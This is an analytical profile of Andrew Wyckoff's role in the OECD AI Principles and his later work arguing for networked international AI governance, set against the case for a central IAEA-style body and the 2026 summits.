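He was more concerned about surveillance. Software that monitors workers might classify someone who looks away from the screen to read a report as not working, or misclassify a pregnant woman's frequent bathroom breaks. He thought audits could help if the auditors were independent. He acknowledged that many suppliers were reluctant to reveal their code, and that it was often unclear which decisions a human needed to check.

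### Did the Principles have any effect?

Standards like these are criticised mainly because nobody has to obey them and because a club of mostly rich countries writes them. *3 reasons you should pay attention to the OECD AI principles*, an opinion piece published in The Hill the week after the launch, acknowledged the temptation to dismiss them as non-binding and of "little real-world impact", but argued that they would become a global reference point. Wyckoff made much the same case to The Innovator, saying that the Principles had informed the EU's AI Act, American work on AI standards and the G20's own principles.

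The criticism about rich countries has proved fairly accurate. The Recommendation had 42 adherents at the start and 46 by December 2023, and the only new ones were Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine. China did not sign in 2019, according to Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence*, and neither China nor India was on the 2023 list. Wyckoff's answer was the G20, which includes China, Russia and Brazil. The G20 did spread the ideas further, but welcoming a related text at a summit is a weaker commitment than adhering to the Recommendation and reporting on it.

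Wyckoff has the stronger argument about legal force, at least for the OECD's definition of an AI system. The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, and the Council of Europe's AI convention, which is a treaty, both adopted it. The definition helps determine which products a law covers, but not what the law requires of them. The version that both adopted dates from November 2023, four months after Wyckoff retired, so he can take credit for the original definition but not for the final wording.

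The evidence on national policy is weaker. Few countries had an AI strategy in 2017, while 41 of the 46 adherents had one by January 2024. Many governments would have written one anyway as AI became more important. The OECD found that most of these strategies had a lot in common with the Principles, but principles this general would match almost any sensible strategy. Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye provide better evidence because they told the OECD they had drawn on the Principles, as does the US standards agency, which used the classification framework in its guidance on AI risk. These examples still concern what governments wrote. To show that the Principles changed how anyone builds or uses AI, the OECD would need cases in which a company or public agency altered a system because of them.

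## What has he done and argued since leaving the OECD?

Wyckoff retired from the OECD in July 2023. His successor, Jerry Sheehan, came from the US National Library of Medicine, which announced the appointment that April in *Jerry Sheehan, Deputy Director of Policy and External Affairs* (2023). Sheehan had worked at the OECD as a senior economist from 2000 to 2006, according to his MWC Barcelona conference biography, *Jerry Sheehan*.

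On June 14, 2023, a few weeks before Wyckoff left the OECD, Japan's ambassador to the organization presented him with the Order of the Rising Sun for promoting digital economy policy, according to the Japanese delegation's *Conferment of Decoration* (2023). The delegation had been more specific about AI in *Commendation Ceremony for Mr. Andrew Wyckoff* (2021), which reports a lesser award and credits him with helping to formulate the OECD's AI Recommendation. It also says the Recommendation built on Japan's own guidelines for AI research, so Japan was not a neutral judge of that work.

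### Posts since 2023

Wyckoff became a nonresident senior fellow at Brookings' Center for Technology Innovation in September 2023, which means he is affiliated with Brookings but not on its staff. Under Brookings' *Summary of Conflict of Interest Rules for Non-Resident Scholars* (2016), nonresidents must use their main affiliation when they testify before Congress, and a resident scholar or another designated person reviews anything they want to publish on the Brookings website. Nonresidents also have more freedom than employees to work elsewhere. Under Brookings' *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2025), employees need advance permission for any board seat, while nonresidents generally just declare their outside activities once a year and file a disclosure form with each publication.

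In the same month he joined the European University Institute in Florence as a visiting senior fellow, and the institute's biography now lists him as a part-time professor. He contributes to a master's specialization in digitalization, technology and media and to courses for executives. At the institute he plans to research AI governance and how digital technology affects industries such as motor vehicles and agriculture. He is also an adjunct associate professor at Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service. His September 2023 CV doesn't list that post, so he probably took it up later.

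Most of his advisory roles predate his retirement. He joined the Norwegian Research Council's international advisory board in 2017. In 2021 he joined a network on the future of work run by Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, and the steering committee of MIT's AI Policy Forum. His role on Singapore's Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data may be an exception, because it appears in his later biographies but not in his 2023 CV. Singapore set up the council in 2018 to advise IMDA, its agency for digital industry and media, on responsible uses of AI and to help it consult companies.

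### The Forum for Cooperation on AI

At Brookings, Wyckoff supports the Forum for Cooperation on AI (FCAI), which Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, founded in 2019. The forum holds regular discussions among officials from Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, together with experts from companies, universities and civil society. Brookings lists its leaders as Cameron Kerry and Elham Tabassi, both of Brookings, and Andrea Renda of CEPS. The discussions follow the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it, so readers cannot identify Wyckoff's own contributions from the published summaries.

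His own views are clearer in *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), an essay he wrote alone for Brookings. It draws lessons for the United Nations from the troubles of GPAI, which was then merging with the OECD's AI work. Canada and France had controlled GPAI's research centers, so other members felt little ownership. Its founders had led members to expect small or voluntary contributions, and staff kept leaving because funding was uncertain. Experts joined expecting to recommend policy, but several governments wanted them to stick to practical tools.

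Wyckoff concluded that any new body would need a precise mandate and at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. He advised the UN to bring together the organizations already working on AI, including those outside the UN system, rather than create a new body. He also advised the UN to weigh speed and capacity as well as inclusiveness.

GPAI's history is good evidence that starting an institution is hard, but weaker evidence against a global agency, because GPAI was small and voluntary and its members disagreed about its purpose from the start. Also, Wyckoff's directorate had hosted GPAI, and he was recommending that it merge with the OECD, where he had worked for about three decades. Two months later he discussed tensions in AI governance with panelists from Microsoft and The Asia Group, a consultancy, at a webinar listed in ITIF's *How Policymakers Should Navigate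 Tensions in Global AI Governance* (2024).

### The argument against a central agency

In February 2025, as governments gathered in Paris for an AI summit, Wyckoff, Kerry, Renda and Joshua Meltzer published *Network architecture for global AI policy*. It makes the fuller case that many linked bodies should handle international AI policy, with no single agency in charge, a position often called distributed governance. According to Brookings, FCAI's leaders had already tested the idea with participants in May 2024.

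Kerry and colleagues think a central agency would be premature because nobody knows enough about what it would have to govern. Developers don't fully understand their own models, and were surprised, for example, by how well language models could write code. Models can also change after release, when other companies train them further on their own data. This makes it hard to say in advance whether a given risk will come from the company that develops a model or the one that uses it, and so which company an agency should regulate.

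They also reject the comparison with nuclear power. Nuclear energy posed an immediate threat to national security but had far fewer uses than electricity, which posed no such threat. AI has uses almost everywhere, as electricity does, and also threatens national security. The protein-folding software that helps chemists discover drugs could also help someone develop a biological weapon, so governments can't restrict it like enriched uranium without losing the drugs it helps discover.

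Another factor is the rivalry between the United States and China. Each supported the other's UN resolution on AI in 2024, but their direct cooperation has been tentative and narrow. A body that includes both can do only what both will accept, while smaller groups of like-minded governments can agree on more. The authors think working in smaller groups has limits, because no broad agreement on military AI is possible until Washington and Beijing agree with each other.

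### What they take from the internet

Kerry and colleagues want AI governance to work like the internet, which has no central governing body. Several loosely connected organizations set the internet's technical rules, and governments have a limited role in them. The internet is also a network of networks, so if one route fails or slows down, data can take another. Similarly, if talks on AI stall in one forum, governments can make progress in another. When several bodies attempt the same task, everyone can see which attempt works. Kerry and colleagues accept that some efforts will overlap and some will fail.

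They also appeal to Metcalfe's law, which says that the benefits of a network grow with roughly the square of the number of its members. The reason is that $n$ members can form

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs. Ten organizations can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so doubling the number of organizations roughly quadruples the channels through which news of a risk can travel. But the same arithmetic applies to the costs. Each of those channels needs staff who go to the meetings and read the documents, and a small country's ministry may have three people for all of them.

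The authors acknowledge two weaknesses in the model. AI raises a much wider range of political questions than getting computers to communicate, so it needs more government involvement. The internet's openness also helped harmful material spread, and engineers had to add security and privacy protections afterwards.

### The G7 and OECD as the main example

Their main example begins with the G7's 2016 discussions, which led to the OECD AI Principles and then to the G20's version. A second round followed the release of ChatGPT, when Japan used its 2023 G7 presidency to launch the Hiroshima AI Process. The White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers, which became the basis for a G7 code of conduct late that year. Another 49 governments joined a group supporting the code, and the OECD developed a system for companies to report how they were following it.

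The authors think it makes sense to start with the G7, even though it is "a distinctly narrow and wealthy group". Its members have legal authority over many of the companies involved, can draw on plenty of experts, and can agree more easily than 193 countries would. The OECD's permanent staff can keep the work going when the G7 presidency passes to another country.

In this account, Wyckoff was partly judging his own work, since he ran the OECD directorate through the first round and retired in the middle of the second. The authors disclose that Kerry took part in reforming ICANN, the organization that manages internet domain names, but add no similar note about Wyckoff and the OECD. Wyckoff's background is public, however, and may well make the account more accurate.

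Their evidence does not fully support their conclusion that networked governance is the only form of international cooperation able to keep up with AI. They point to the burst of activity in 2023 that produced the Hiroshima process, the White House commitments and the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, all of them voluntary. These examples show that a network can produce documents quickly, but they give little indication of whether companies then behave differently.

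### What they concede about poorer countries

Kerry and colleagues acknowledge that Africa is largely missing from this network. It has few internet connections for its size and population, and its share of venture investment in AI is so small that it barely shows on their chart. They cite an estimate that total AI investment came to $763 billion in the United States and $97 billion in China. They write that many people in rich countries worry that AI could threaten human existence, while most countries with little AI see going without it as the existential risk.

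They want the G7 to involve more governments and want the organizations that write technical standards to open up to poorer countries, partly because the results will otherwise lack legitimacy. They want the UN to have an important role in organizing support for development, but they expect most of the money and practical work to come from development banks, national aid programs, charities and companies. The UN's advisory body on AI had proposed a fund managed by the UN Secretariat, but the General Assembly did not support it. That leaves poorer countries dependent on donors who have their own reasons for giving. One $100 million US commitment consisted of $30 million in foreign aid and the rest in money or credits from AI companies.

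### The case for a central body

UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever have called for a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The model is appealing because the IAEA can send inspectors into nuclear plants, whereas the OECD AI Principles give no one the authority to enter a data center.

Another issue is who gets a say. Every country has a seat at the UN, and Camelli and de Mooij (2026) devote a chapter of *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* to why the UN must lead. CIGI's *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (2024) calls on private donors to get an institution started. At a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026, Guterres warned against letting the world "vibe-code" its future, a reference to building software by telling an AI what you want.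 He called for a global governance system, controls on autonomous weapons and secure access to AI for developing countries. Voluntary networks are poorly suited to achieving these goals, because the countries that would have to give something up can stay out.

A network also leaves gaps. Kerry and colleagues themselves warn that companies can exploit differences between national rules, and that countries may compete to have the weakest rules. One obvious remedy is a body that can set a minimum standard for everyone.

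The internet analogy is weakest on this point. When a cable breaks, the message still arrives as long as one other route works. But if one country lets a company release a dangerous model, that single failure is enough to cause harm, even if twenty other countries have strict rules, because the model can spread across borders.

Compliance also works differently. Almost every network follows the internet's protocols because ignoring them would cut it off, but a company can ignore a voluntary code and still sell its product. The internet is also less decentralized than the analogy suggests, since it relies on a single system of names and addresses, which ICANN coordinates.

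None of this shows that a central agency would work. The United States and China would have to let it inspect their most valuable companies, and neither seems likely to agree. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expected the world to end up with a patchwork of overlapping institutions, and Wyckoff used the same term, "regime complex", in his GPAI essay. That forecast looks sound, but Kerry and colleagues tend to conflate whether a patchwork is likely with whether it will be good enough. Their case is most convincing for research, technical standards and shared definitions, where trying several approaches is useful, and least convincing for the rare dangers that worry supporters of an IAEA for AI.

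### Mapping the network in 2026

By 2026 the network had grown hard to follow. That July, Wyckoff co-wrote *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026), which describes a draft report, *Decoding AI Governance*, that FCAI had discussed in April. The report sorts AI policies into layers by how abstract they are. The number of layers had risen from eight in 2020 to 15 in 2025. The report also plots policies by subject, such as safety or transparency.

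A third tool, "anchors and hooks", traces how they connect. An anchor is a text that others build on, and a hook is a text that builds on an anchor. One text can be both. The Hiroshima reporting system is an anchor for other work on managing risk, and it becomes a hook when someone links it to the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act. Such links could save a company from repeating work. If it already follows an international standard for managing AI, a good map would show which parts of the American risk framework it has also satisfied.

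Participants in the April discussion did not think the number of rules was a problem in itself, but some said that reconciling them burdened small organizations and public agencies most. This is a drawback of the duplication that the 2025 paper had mostly presented as a strength. Participants also warned against calling too many texts anchors, and saw the OECD's AI Principles and definition of AI as among the closest to universal anchors. If so, the network depends heavily on a few central texts.

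### A summer of summits

In August 2026, Wyckoff co-wrote *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the summer's meetings. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on July 6–7 and invited all 193 member states to take part alongside companies, researchers and civil society. It received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

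A UN scientific panel of 40 members presented its first report there, warning that by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act. The panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies, to avoid politicizing its findings. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. This falls far short of an IAEA for AI, and it fits the 2025 paper's prediction that great-power rivalry would limit what the UN could do.

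Meanwhile, China was building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it in 2025, with Shanghai as its likely base, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026. Speakers at FCAI's July discussion noted that no Western countries and few African ones had signed, and described the launch as more about appearances than clear commitments.

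The United States favored voluntary rules at home and its own coalition abroad. A June 2 executive order invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release, and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. It put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge. The US standards agency, which already had testing agreements with leading AI companies, got only a consultative role. It was unclear whether those agreements would connect to the new arrangement, even though both were within the same government.

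Abroad, 24 signatories had joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Many of them wanted reassurance that they would keep access to leading American models, because the US government had held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. A decision in Washington could cut off even countries that belonged to such groups, and another forum could not easily bypass it.

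The G7 example had also become less convincing. Governments updated the Hiroshima reporting system in May, but the G7 leaders did not mention the process in the texts they adopted at Évian in June. Several FCAI participants worried that Pax Silica and China's new organization would divide the debate into two camps. The 2025 paper's argument had depended on many linked hubs, but these were two large ones with very few links between them.

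Participants doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving models that anyone can download. One speaker, whom the summary does not identify, thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions. Wyckoff had recommended much the same in his 2024 essay.
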